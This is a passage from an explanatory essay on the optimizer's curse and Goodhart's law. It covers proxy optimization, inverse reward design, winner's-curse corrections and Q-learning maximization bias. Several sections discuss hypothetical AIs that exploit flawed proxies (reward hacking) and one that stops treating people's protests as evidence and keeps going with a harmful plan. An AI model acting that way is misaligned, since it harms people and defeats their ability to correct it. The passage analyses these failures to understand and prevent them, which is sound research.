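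Yudkowsky uses V for what people truly value (in the earlier formulas, V was an estimate) and U for the proxy that the AI optimizes. Because of the optimizer's curse, an AI that looks for high values of U tends to find options where U is too high, even if it isn't trying to exploit mistakes. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow with the AI's abilities, since a more powerful AI searches more options and can find smaller loopholes.

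### What learning leaves uncorrected

An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat U as a mere estimate and improve it as it learns. Yudkowsky agrees that designers would want this, but they must still define what U is an estimate of. He calls this formal target T. The designers hope that T means the same as V, but they may have made a mistake. The total error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

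The first part comes from the AI's limited knowledge, so learning and shrinkage both reduce it. The second part comes from how the AI's goal is defined. Everything the AI learns is evidence about T, so it can become certain about T without getting any closer to V.

Suppose an AI compares 30 plans whose true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The designers' definition adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 to each plan's value. The AI's estimates of T also contain errors, which get smaller as it learns. All the distributions are normal, and the AI applies the right shrinkage for estimating T.

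| Standard deviation of the AI's error about T | AI's forecast for the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 111 | 89 | 22 |
| 100 | 170 | 136 | 34 |
| 0 | 228 | 183 | 45 |

The AI's forecasts of T are correct on average, so by its own standard its plans turn out as well as it expects. But the chosen plan's value on V is always a fifth less than the forecast, and the absolute size of that gap doubles as the AI learns. Multiplying every forecast by 0.8 would remove the gap, but the AI would still choose the same plan. The AI also can't discover the factor 0.8, because evidence about T doesn't show how far T is from V.

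Even so, learning doubles the true value of the chosen plan in this example. A flawed target is therefore not enough to make optimization harmful, and Yudkowsky's more alarming conclusion requires a worse kind of flaw.

### An AI that stops treating protest as evidence

Yudkowsky illustrates such a flaw with an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first, the AI knows little about brains and is very uncertain about T. Brains produce behaviour, so it treats what people say and do as evidence. If someone warns it that killing the cat would be bad, it lowers its estimate of that plan's value.

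Later, the AI scans a human brain in detail and resolves its uncertainty. The best action under the designers' definition is then to "feed humans heroin because that is what human brains maximally want". People shout at the AI to stop, but it no longer learns anything about T from their shouting.

The shrinkage formula shows why the AI almost ignores the protest after the brain scan. Suppose the AI's uncertainty about a plan's value has a standard deviation of 10, and a protest is a signal about that value with an error of the same size. The AI then moves its estimate halfway toward the value the protest indicates. If the brain scan reduces the uncertainty to 0.1, the weight on the protest falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 100), or about one ten-thousandth. This weighting is correct for learning about T, but the people protesting are trying to tell the AI about V.

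The definition was wrong from the start, but while the AI was uncertain, its caution kept it away from the plans the definition overrated. A designer who tested the AI at this stage could have concluded that it was safe.

A designer could make people's objections part of the AI's goal, for example by telling it to do only what people don't object to. But a plan that prevented people from objecting would then also score well.

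### Ordinary errors and extreme cases

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization. Two involve someone's actions. A regulator's intervention can change the relation between the proxy and the goal, and other people can exploit the proxy for their own ends. The other two, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection.

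Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse applied to a proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. The 30 plans above are an example. Yudkowsky's entry credits Garrabrant with a similar example, in which the proxy is normally distributed and correlated with the goal, and picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

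In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal is different at extreme values. This can happen because the proxy rests on a model that is accurate only near the cases used to build it. Suppose the true relation is

goal = proxy − 0.01 × proxy³

and the designers have seen only cases where the proxy lies between 0 and 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.01 there, so they reasonably conclude that the goal equals the proxy. The goal actually peaks at about 3.8, when the proxy is about 5.8. When the proxy reaches 10, the goal is back to zero, and at 20 it is −60.

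Shrinkage fitted to the ordinary cases barely changes the forecast. If those cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cubic term accounts for so little of the variation that the shrinkage factor is about 0.9999. An option with a proxy value of 20 therefore still has a forecast of almost exactly 20. Pushing the proxy higher also makes the result worse, which does not happen in the regressional case.

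The relation can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. A rule relating wind speed to height may also be correct near the ground but fail above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. More data from within that layer wouldn't reveal the failure.

The heroin example fits the extremal category. People's wants are a fair guide to what is good for them in much of ordinary life, but that guide fails when an AI searches for whatever it could make people want most.

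### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The strongest reply is that an AI should treat the goal it receives as evidence about what its designer wanted, not as a definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for reward functions, which are rules that score outcomes. The designer chose the reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations and poor evidence about others.

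In one example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. If Rob later encounters lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice probably chose a function that works well in the world she trained Rob in. For any possible true reward, the probability that she would write a particular function is proportional to

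exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the function produces in training)

The number β represents how good a designer Rob takes Alice to be. Rob uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the function she wrote to the rewards she might have intended. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every function she could have written, so the researchers approximate it. In one version, Rob treats the behaviour that her function produces in training as if it were β demonstrations by an expert.

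Suppose the true reward for crossing a square of lava could be −10, 0 or +10, and Rob initially considers all three equally likely. Because there was no lava in training, Alice was equally likely to write her function whichever value is true, so Rob still considers them equally likely. He can be more certain about grass, because her function made him avoid it in training, and she would be unlikely to write such a function if she wanted him to drive on it.

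Uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. If a route across two lava squares saves three steps worth one point each, its average value is +3, because the possible rewards for lava average to zero. But its value could be as low as −17, so a robot that compares routes by their worst case will go around the lava. The researchers therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which steers the robot away from places where the reward is uncertain.

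Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world called Lavaland. In one test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, so some squares registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that followed the stated reward went to those squares, but the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava and had to detect from raw observations that the terrain was unfamiliar. They report that their method substantially outperformed following the stated reward literally, though only in a simple world whose hazards they had designed.

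*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a later paper, gives the robot more evidence by having designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The method treats these functions as observations and combines them into a single reward function. The study found that this made the designers' task easier and improved the robot's behaviour. If one of Alice's environments had contained lava, she would probably have noticed the omission.

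A more recent proposal, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), works with an imperfect learned reward and uses uncertainty as a sign of where that reward may be wrong. This replaces the assumption that the goal is right with the weaker one that the AI will be uncertain where the goal is wrong.

### Flaws in the measure of uncertainty

Yudkowsky doubts even this weaker assumption. The AI's uncertainty about T is only a proxy for the distance between U and V, and a search through enough options will find some where the uncertainty is small but the distance is large. He describes two ways this can happen. The AI may have underestimated its uncertainty about T, much as an evaluator can misjudge the size of an error, or it may be rightly certain about T where T differs from V.

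He expects the second problem to become more common as the AI improves. A better AI makes fewer mistakes about its own uncertainty, but it also has less of the uncertainty that made it cautious.

Lava is a relatively easy hazard because it looks unlike anything in training. Suppose instead that one route in a thousand crosses thin ice that Rob's sensors read as dirt. Rob has seen plenty of dirt, so he isn't cautious about it. If the icy routes are always quicker than the safe ones, he will take one whenever he finds it. The chance that at least one route crosses ice is 1% when he compares ten routes, 63% for a thousand, and almost 100% for ten thousand. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, although, as with the mislabelled interventions, a longer search increases the effect only of flaws that raise an option's score.

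Designers could try to make the AI so uncertain that it never underestimates the danger. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence could ever reduce the uncertainty, a person shouting "Stop!" wouldn't count as evidence, and the AI would ignore it again. He also argues that an AI that avoided everything that might conceivably be bad might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and the AI's search would find the mistakes in their definition of "safe".

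Critics can repeat this argument against any safeguard that someone has to define, which makes it hard to refute. But it doesn't show how much harm the remaining flaws would do. Inverse reward design could still prevent many accidents in robots that search a limited set of plans, even if it isn't enough for the far more powerful AI that Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Attempts to state the conditions

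Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies. His entry offers only a hint, using the example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than there are now, but the AI would get the most smiles by filling space with microscopic smiley faces, which would destroy happiness. He suspects that this asymmetry between the goal and its proxy is part of the missing condition.

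*The reverse Goodhart problem* raises the further difficulty of explaining why the proxy U should be too high at its extremes rather than too low. For any true values V, there are mirror-image values V′ = 2U − V that differ from U by the same amount in the opposite direction. If U gives a plan 100 points and V gives it 60, V′ gives it 140. An AI that optimized U would disappoint people whose values were V and pleasantly surprise people whose values were V′.

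One answer in the discussion is that a proxy chosen only because it matched the goal in past cases will almost certainly fail to match it near the optimum. The assumption of unbiased errors also breaks the symmetry between V and V′. In the example of the 30 plans, the target averages V for any given V, but only three quarters of V′ for any given V′, so it can't be an unbiased measure of both. This argument works for ordinary noise, but nobody can check whether a goal someone wrote by hand has unbiased errors.

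Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, quote Yudkowsky's admission and try to give conditions for the regressional case. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and show that the result depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, optimizing the proxy never does worse on average than choosing at random. Without independence, it can do worse even if the errors are unbiased. This happens in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, discussed earlier, because the bad actions also had the largest errors.

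El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply results of this kind to general-purpose AI. They point out that limited data, model size and computing power keep a trained system from fully meeting its stated objective. Even if a system met it perfectly, that objective would differ from what its developers intended. This difference is Yudkowsky's gap between T and V.

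Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy or know in advance when further optimization will become harmful. They consider harm a plausible default and call for a limit on optimization. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely. To argue that harm is likely, they rely on another argument, that a proxy leaves out many things people care about and the discrepancy can grow along any of them.

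Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this situation from a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The model describes the world by a list of features, all of which people value, but the proxy counts only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could still raise the proxy by moving resources from an omitted feature to one that counts. The basic model has no uncertainty, so shrinkage has nothing to correct.

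In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20. The table shows an optimizer that starts with 3 of each and gives up beauty only when it can't increase happiness otherwise.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
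| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The true value rises at first, while there are spare resources, and then falls well below its starting point. But if the world instead starts with only 2 of each, the true value starts at 4, so even the final 4.25 is an improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm doesn't distinguish these two cases. Neth objects that it guarantees a loss only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it wrongly excludes any value system with a limit on how bad things can get. He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. Actual Balance holds when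 the world starts with 3 of each and fails when it starts with 2.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world already contains a moderate amount of many things that people value and can't easily measure. His result concerns only what happens eventually, so a proxy could be useful for a long time before then. He also doubts that having an AI learn people's preferences would avoid the problem, since learning them seems no easier than building a good proxy. Using several proxies helps, but all of them can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

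*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant describe don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. It recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use, because a correlation in ordinary cases is only limited evidence that the proxy will work under that pressure.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead examines how much information about people's true goals a proxy must contain, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and people would be better off with an agent that ignored the proxy. But under one further condition, an agent with sufficiently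 limited abilities can improve on the present even if its proxy contains very few bits, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The catastrophe result applies to agents that maximize the proxy they receive, so it doesn't directly settle what would happen if an agent treated the proxy as evidence about people's true goals, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose.

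## The view that the selection procedure should change

Many statisticians and reinforcement-learning researchers would rather change how people choose or judge options than rely on having the right prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed estimates of a winning option's value that need no prior. They had found that an estimated prior can perform badly. In simulations based on data about American neighbourhoods, they fitted a normal prior to the estimates and used it to calculate ranges for the true values. Depending on the metropolitan area, the ranges contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time. They did worst, on average, in areas where a normal distribution fitted badly.

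### Judging the winner on separate data

With sample splitting, the analyst needs to know neither the prior nor the size of the errors. Luck that helped an option win stays in the part of the data she used for choosing, so the estimate from the other part is right on average, as it would be for an option she had picked in advance. (A misspecified model defeats the method by making the same mistake in both parts.)

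The earlier example of two web pages showed that splitting the data leads to worse choices. If the analyst uses more of the data for choosing, she has less left for the forecast. In titotal's first simulation, with 30 interventions and errors of 50 lives when the evaluator uses all her data, the trade-off is as follows.

| Share of the data for choosing | Lives saved by the chosen intervention, on average | Typical error of the reported estimate |
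|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 | 71 |
| 80% | 178 | 112 |
| 90% | 181 | 158 |
| 100% | 183 | (no data left) |

An equal split saves 16 fewer lives per million dollars. A 90% share saves only two fewer, but the typical error is then almost as large as the value she wants to know.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the two halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. The two halves may produce different winners, though, and then the average describes neither. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed the overestimate best when the options were equally good or nearly so, while the uncorrected estimate did best when one option was clearly ahead. In their simulation of the Optimizely platform, Bayesian shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors, but no method was best on all seven of their measures.

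Splitting is also awkward when a computer searches a continuous range of decisions, such as how much stock to order. Suppose an analyst has n observations of a quantity with variance σ² and picks the single forecast with the lowest average squared error on them, which is their mean. The squared error averages σ²(1 − 1/n) on those observations but σ²(1 + 1/n) on new ones. With a variance of 100 and 100 observations, the average squared error appears to be 99 but is 101 on new data. There are several ways to correct this underestimate.

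- Fivefold cross-validation holds out a fifth of the data at a time and chooses on the rest. It gives 101.25, slightly too high, because each forecast uses only 80 observations.
- Leaving out one observation at a time gives 101.01, but the analyst has to solve the problem 100 more times.
- Adding 2σ²/n to the original figure gives 101 with no further computation.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derived formulas of the last kind for a much wider class of problems. In one test, they used 100 observations of 40 assets to choose how cautious a portfolio selection method should be. The uncorrected estimates of performance were too optimistic, and those from fivefold cross-validation were too pessimistic. Their formula's estimates were close enough to the true performance to identify the best setting, so the correction improved the decision as well as the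 forecast. Unlike cross-validation, the formula requires the analyst to know the mathematical form of the costs and of the decision rule.

### Correcting for the fact that an option won

An analyst can also choose with all the data and correct the forecast afterwards. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, isn't enough. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that this interval contains the true value 95% of the time for an option fixed in advance, but not for the winner. If 13 options are equally good and have independent normal errors, the winner's interval contains its true value only when the largest error is below 1.96 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 0.975^13, or 72%, and it falls to 8% with 100 options.

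Andrews and colleagues instead ask which true value would make the winning option's estimate unsurprising, given that the option won. The method works as follows for independent estimates with normal errors.

1. Find the runner-up's estimate. The winner couldn't have won with a lower one, so its estimate must come from the part of a normal distribution above that point.
2. For each possible true value of the winner, calculate the chance that a winning estimate would be higher than the one observed.
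3. Report the true value for which this chance is one half.

The result is as likely to be too high as too low. Solving the equation for several cases shows how strongly the correction depends on the winner's lead. Both columns are in standard deviations of the winner's error.

| Lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract from the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
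| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 |

After a narrow win, the corrected estimate can be far below the runner-up's raw estimate. A much worse option would rarely win, but when it did, its lead would usually be narrow, so a narrow lead is weak evidence about how good the winner is. The confidence intervals become extremely wide for the same reason.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most uses. It first calculates a range wide enough to hold for all the options at once with 99.5% probability, then applies the correction only to true values within that range. This keeps the intervals from becoming extremely wide, but the stated coverage then holds only on average over the options that might win, not separately for each one.

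They tried both methods on JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed little effect. In San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group over the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then had 12 other sites copy the San Jose programme, and participants there earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. At the four sites that followed the model most closely, they earned $1,556 less.

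This looks like a clear example of the curse. Andrews and colleagues simulated 13 sites to see how large the curse could be. Because noise exaggerates differences, they made the sites' true effects vary about half as much as the measured ones. The estimate for the best-looking site was too high almost 90% of the time, typically by nearly $2,000. Choosing a site with only half the data led to a site whose true effect was $514 lower, a drop of more than a quarter.

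But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that both corrections changed its estimate by no more than $3, and the corrected forecasts for the copied programme still excluded its actual results. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really worked less well elsewhere, perhaps because the San Jose centre had unusually close links with local employers. A correction for sampling error can't predict that kind of difference between cities. The trial's standard errors are no longer available, so they had to reconstruct them, but the true errors would have to be 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones to change their conclusion.

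The corrections mattered more in the neighbourhood data. Andrews and colleagues considered moving families with housing vouchers to the areas where poor children had later earned the most. The raw estimates implied that children would end up 12.25 percentiles higher in the income distribution than in the average area where voucher families lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 and the fully conditional one 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 percentiles wide for the raw estimates, 3.58 for the hybrid ones and 21.46 for the conditional ones. Isaiah Andrews told an interviewer that the ideal is a method that is "both reliable and telling us as much as possible" (Dizikes, 2024, *MIT Economists Reveal How To Outsmart the Winner’s Curse*), but these widths show how hard it is to achieve both.

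*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method still requires normally distributed errors with variances and correlations that the analyst knows or can estimate. The method also makes a slight correction even when the winner is so far ahead that none is needed. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) change the selection procedure by adding a little randomness, so that a close runner-up sometimes wins. Because they know exactly how much randomness they added, they can calculate shorter intervals. They report that their selections are nearly as good as taking the highest scores, and they propose the method for clinical trials and AI model leaderboards.

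### Maximization bias in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It may take the maximum of noisy estimates millions of times, and each maximum can affect later ones. One of the most popular methods, Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is an estimate of the total reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the program moves Q(s, a) toward

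r + γ × (the highest Q in s′)

The discount factor γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. The highest Q in s′ tends to belong to an action with a positive estimation error, so it is too high on average. The update passes part of this overestimate into the value of s, and later updates pass it into the values of the situations that lead to s.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect for errors that are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε. With n equally good actions, a single update is too high by an average of

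γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The largest of n random points between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). For points between −ε and +ε, the average is 2εn/(n + 1) − ε, or ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The highest signal in Kagel and Levin's auctions exceeds the true value by the same amount on average. The formula gives the worst case, and the bias disappears if the best action is so far ahead that errors can't change the order. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in robot navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

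The overestimate can grow far beyond the original errors. Write c for ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) and suppose that every situation has equally good actions and that the errors never average out. The overestimate B then settles where B = γ(B + c), so

B = γc/(1 − γ)

With five actions, errors of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, c is 0.67 and B is about 12.7.

Thrun and Schwartz also worked out when overestimation should stop a program from learning. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal. The last action before the goal is worth 1 and the one before it is worth γ, but the program overestimates the earlier one at γ(1 + c). If γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), the earlier action looks better than the one that reaches the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, this happens for any γ above 0.83. For paths of 60 steps, their worst-case analysis requires errors below 0.0094.

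They tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle. Even with the most successful of several learning methods, the robot completely failed to learn when γ was 0.98 or more. With one of the less successful methods, the estimated values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

### Using two sets of estimates

Van Hasselt's 2010 paper *Double Q-learning* illustrates the problem with roulette. A program can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and the program can leave afterwards, so the true value of such a bet is −$0.053. After 100,000 trials of every action, the Q-learning estimates for all the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. With more weight on recent results, they were still between $9.58 and $9.64. All the bets were overestimated by nearly the same amount, so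 their order was hardly affected. But leaving is worth exactly $0, so a program that followed these estimates would never leave.

His remedy brings sample splitting into the learning process.

1. The program keeps two tables of values, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random.
2. To update A, it finds the action with the highest value in A for the new situation.
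3. It then takes that action's value from B and uses it in the update. To update B, it swaps the two tables.

Table B is built from different experiences, so an error that made an action look best in table A doesn't carry over. When the program acts, it can average the two tables, so all its data still informs its choices. In the roulette game, the estimates approached the true values much faster than under ordinary Q-learning.

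Choosing an option with one set of estimates and valuing it with a second, independent set can underestimate the value of the best option. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options worth −1, 0 and +1, the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. The second set would give the same average, which is correct for the chosen option but 0.32 below the value of the best one.

Even so, the method can lead to better decisions. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid, where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability and reaching the goal gave +5. The best policy was to go straight to the goal, which earned an average of 0.2 per step. Double Q-learning earned much more than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting square's value was hardly more accurate.

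The bias can arise even when rewards aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that average zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), even if the errors aren't independent or random. With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 2, the overestimate is at least 1.

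They then studied DQN, a neural network program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image. These games contain no randomness, which should have made them an easy case. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN six times on each of six games and compared its predicted scores with its actual scores. The predictions were consistently too high, sometimes enormously, and in two games with extreme overestimation, the scores fell when the overestimation began. DQN already kept an older copy of its network, so the researchers let the current network pick an action and used the older copy to estimate its value. The two networks aren't independent, but this small change made the predictions more accurate and greatly improved the scores in several games.

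These results go against the view that the curse affects only forecasts. The errors differ between situations, so each update passes on wrong information about which situations are worth reaching. Overestimating every action equally would do no harm, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in reinforcement learning and returns to double Q-learning as a remedy for deep networks.

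### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Some programs learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and plan by comparing sequences of actions. The planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick sequences whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans of ten steps each, and the prediction for each step has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one point. The total error for each plan then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the best-looking plan will appear about ten points better than it is.

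Real models also make larger errors in unfamiliar situations. A model trained on recordings of careful drivers has hardly any data on cars leaving the road, so it might predict that driving across a muddy field saves time. A planner that considers enough routes will find that shortcut. If the program can test its plans, it improves the model after the car gets stuck once. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't test its plans and has to learn from a fixed set of records, for example because experiments on patients or in traffic would be too dangerous.

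A common remedy is to rank each option by

estimate − k × uncertainty

where k sets how cautious the program is. To measure uncertainty, researchers often train several models on the same data and see how much their predictions differ.

A short proof shows what the penalty achieves. Suppose the estimate V of each option is within a known distance u of its true value μ, and the program ranks options by V − u. For the chosen option and the truly best one,

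μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − u(chosen) ≥ V(best) − u(best) ≥ μ(best) − 2u(best)

The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best option, however uncertain the others are. Without the penalty, the loss could be as large as the uncertainty about the best option plus the uncertainty about the chosen one. If the best option's estimate is within 1 of its true value and another's is within 100, the penalty reduces the largest possible loss from 101 to 2.

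Normally distributed errors can be any size, but the penalty still helps. In the earlier example of ten actions, choosing the highest estimate picked a bad one about 90% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error from each estimate lowers this to about 40%, and subtracting two lowers it to 5–6%.

The next table shows the average number of lives saved when an evaluator applies penalties to titotal's mixed field, where the errors have standard deviations of 50 lives for grounded interventions and 200 for speculative ones.

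| Rule | Speculative true effects have a spread of 100 | Speculative true effects have a spread of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 89 | 621 |
| Subtract one standard deviation of the error | 124 | 619 |
| Subtract two | 151 | 601 |
| Subtract three | 156 | 543 |
| Shrink as if the spread were 100 | 157 | 457 |

A penalty of two standard deviations gets most of the benefit of correct shrinkage in the first case and loses only about 3% in the second, where shrinkage based on the wrong prior loses more than a quarter. To apply the penalty, the evaluator has to know the size of the errors but not how much the true effects vary, which is an advantage when the prior is unknown.

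The penalty doesn't help if the measure of uncertainty is wrong. If some interventions labelled "grounded" are really speculative, an evaluator who trusts the label subtracts the same 100 lives from every intervention with that label, and their order doesn't change. Several models trained on the same data can also agree because they share a mistake, in which case the muddy field would look both quick and certain.

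The penalized figures are also poor forecasts. An intervention with an estimate of 300 lives and an error of 200 scores −100 after a two-standard-deviation penalty, even though it should save 60 lives on average if the spread of true effects is 100. Noah Haber proposed that GiveWell rank programmes by their 20th percentile, which amounts to a penalty of about 0.84 standard deviations for a normal distribution.

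### Settling for a good enough option

Someone who looks at fewer options is less likely to come across one with a serious hidden flaw. One way to search less is satisficing, which means accepting the first option whose estimate passes a threshold, but this doesn't remove the overestimate. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, since it requires neither rival bidders nor a comparison of options.

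Selection can cause overestimation even when there is only one project. Suppose the project is worth nothing, the estimate has a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, and the firm approves the project if the estimate is positive. The firm approves it half the time, and in those cases the estimate averages about $8 million.

In titotal's first simulation, an evaluator who funds the first intervention to score above 100 lives examines about five on average. The intervention she chooses is estimated to save 161 lives on average but saves 129. This gap of 32 lives is a fifth of the estimate. Comparing all 30 interventions would widen the gap to 45 lives but save 54 more lives. If she instead raises the threshold to 200, the chosen intervention saves about 196 lives, but the gap grows to 49 and she examines 27 interventions on average.

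A low threshold therefore mainly protects her against flaws she doesn't know about, such as the wrong labels in the earlier example, which were far more common among the highest scores.

Limited time is another reason to stop early, even without estimation errors. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Langendorf and Burgess, 2025) models someone who tries one strategy after another and can stop at any point and keep the current one. Langendorf and Burgess prove that the best reward threshold for stopping is above the average reward but finite.

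Suppose a visitor has ten evenings in a town whose restaurants are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. She tries a new one each evening until one meets her standard, then keeps returning to it. If she settles for the first restaurant, the quality of her ten dinners totals 500 on average. The average total is 700 with a standard of 50, about 737 with a standard of 70, and about 657 with a standard of 90. If she never settles, it is 500 again.

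### When uncertainty is a reason to try an option

When a decision recurs, uncertainty about an option can be a reason to choose it. A program that always takes the highest estimate will correct its overestimates, because it keeps choosing those options and observes the results, but it may never correct an underestimate, because the low estimate can keep it from choosing that option again.

Upper-confidence-bound rules deal with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version picks the option with the highest value of

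average reward so far + √(2 ln t/n)

where t is the total number of choices so far and n is how often the program has tried that option. Suppose that after 100 choices, one option has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another 0.5 over ten. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.46, so the program tries the second one again. Each trial shrinks that option's bonus, and if its average stays low, the program soon goes back to the first.

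The overestimates in Q-learning don't serve this purpose. Van Hasselt notes that in roulette, a starting value of $0 would already be optimistic, yet the program valued each bet at almost $10 or more after trying it 100,000 times. An exploration bonus shrinks as the program learns more about an option, whereas maximization bias can remain large even for options it has tried many times.

Whether to add uncertainty to an estimate or subtract it depends on how often the choice will recur and how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a familiar option always yields 25, while a new one yields either 0 or 40 every time, with equal probability, and one trial reveals which. The new option is worth only 20 on average, so someone choosing once should take the familiar one. Someone choosing twice should try the new one first, because she can then use the better option for her second choice. She expects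 20 from the first choice and 32.5 from the second, for a total of 52.5, compared with 50 from taking the familiar option twice.

If the bad result is a loss of 200 instead of 0, the trial is worthwhile only if she will choose more than 15 times. If the bad result puts her out of business, the trial is never worthwhile, because the new option then pays 40 per round half the time and nothing otherwise.

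An upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, suits a website testing headlines on thousands of visitors, since a bad headline does little harm and the site can replace it within hours. A hospital that has to set a treatment policy from old records should instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, because it can't learn from a trial and a mistake would harm patients. If the choice is final but all the estimates are equally reliable, neither a bonus nor a penalty changes the ranking. It is then best to choose using all the data and correct the forecast separately.

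A pilot project can split one large choice into two smaller ones. The Department of Labor did this when it tested the San Jose training programme at 12 more sites to see whether it could be a model elsewhere. San Jose's high estimate was a good reason to run the test. The poor results showed that the programme didn't transfer, which correcting the original estimate could not have shown.

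## Does a wider search still find better options?

Comparing more options should lead to better choices if choosing the top-ranked option is sound, but it could lead to worse ones if a search magnifies the flaws in the estimates, as Yudkowsky argues. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good options, and on whether the errors are related to the options' true values.

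### When the errors are normal

In titotal's first simulation, the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 100 and 50 lives respectively. In this case, a wider search increases the disappointment, but it increases the true value of the chosen intervention by more.

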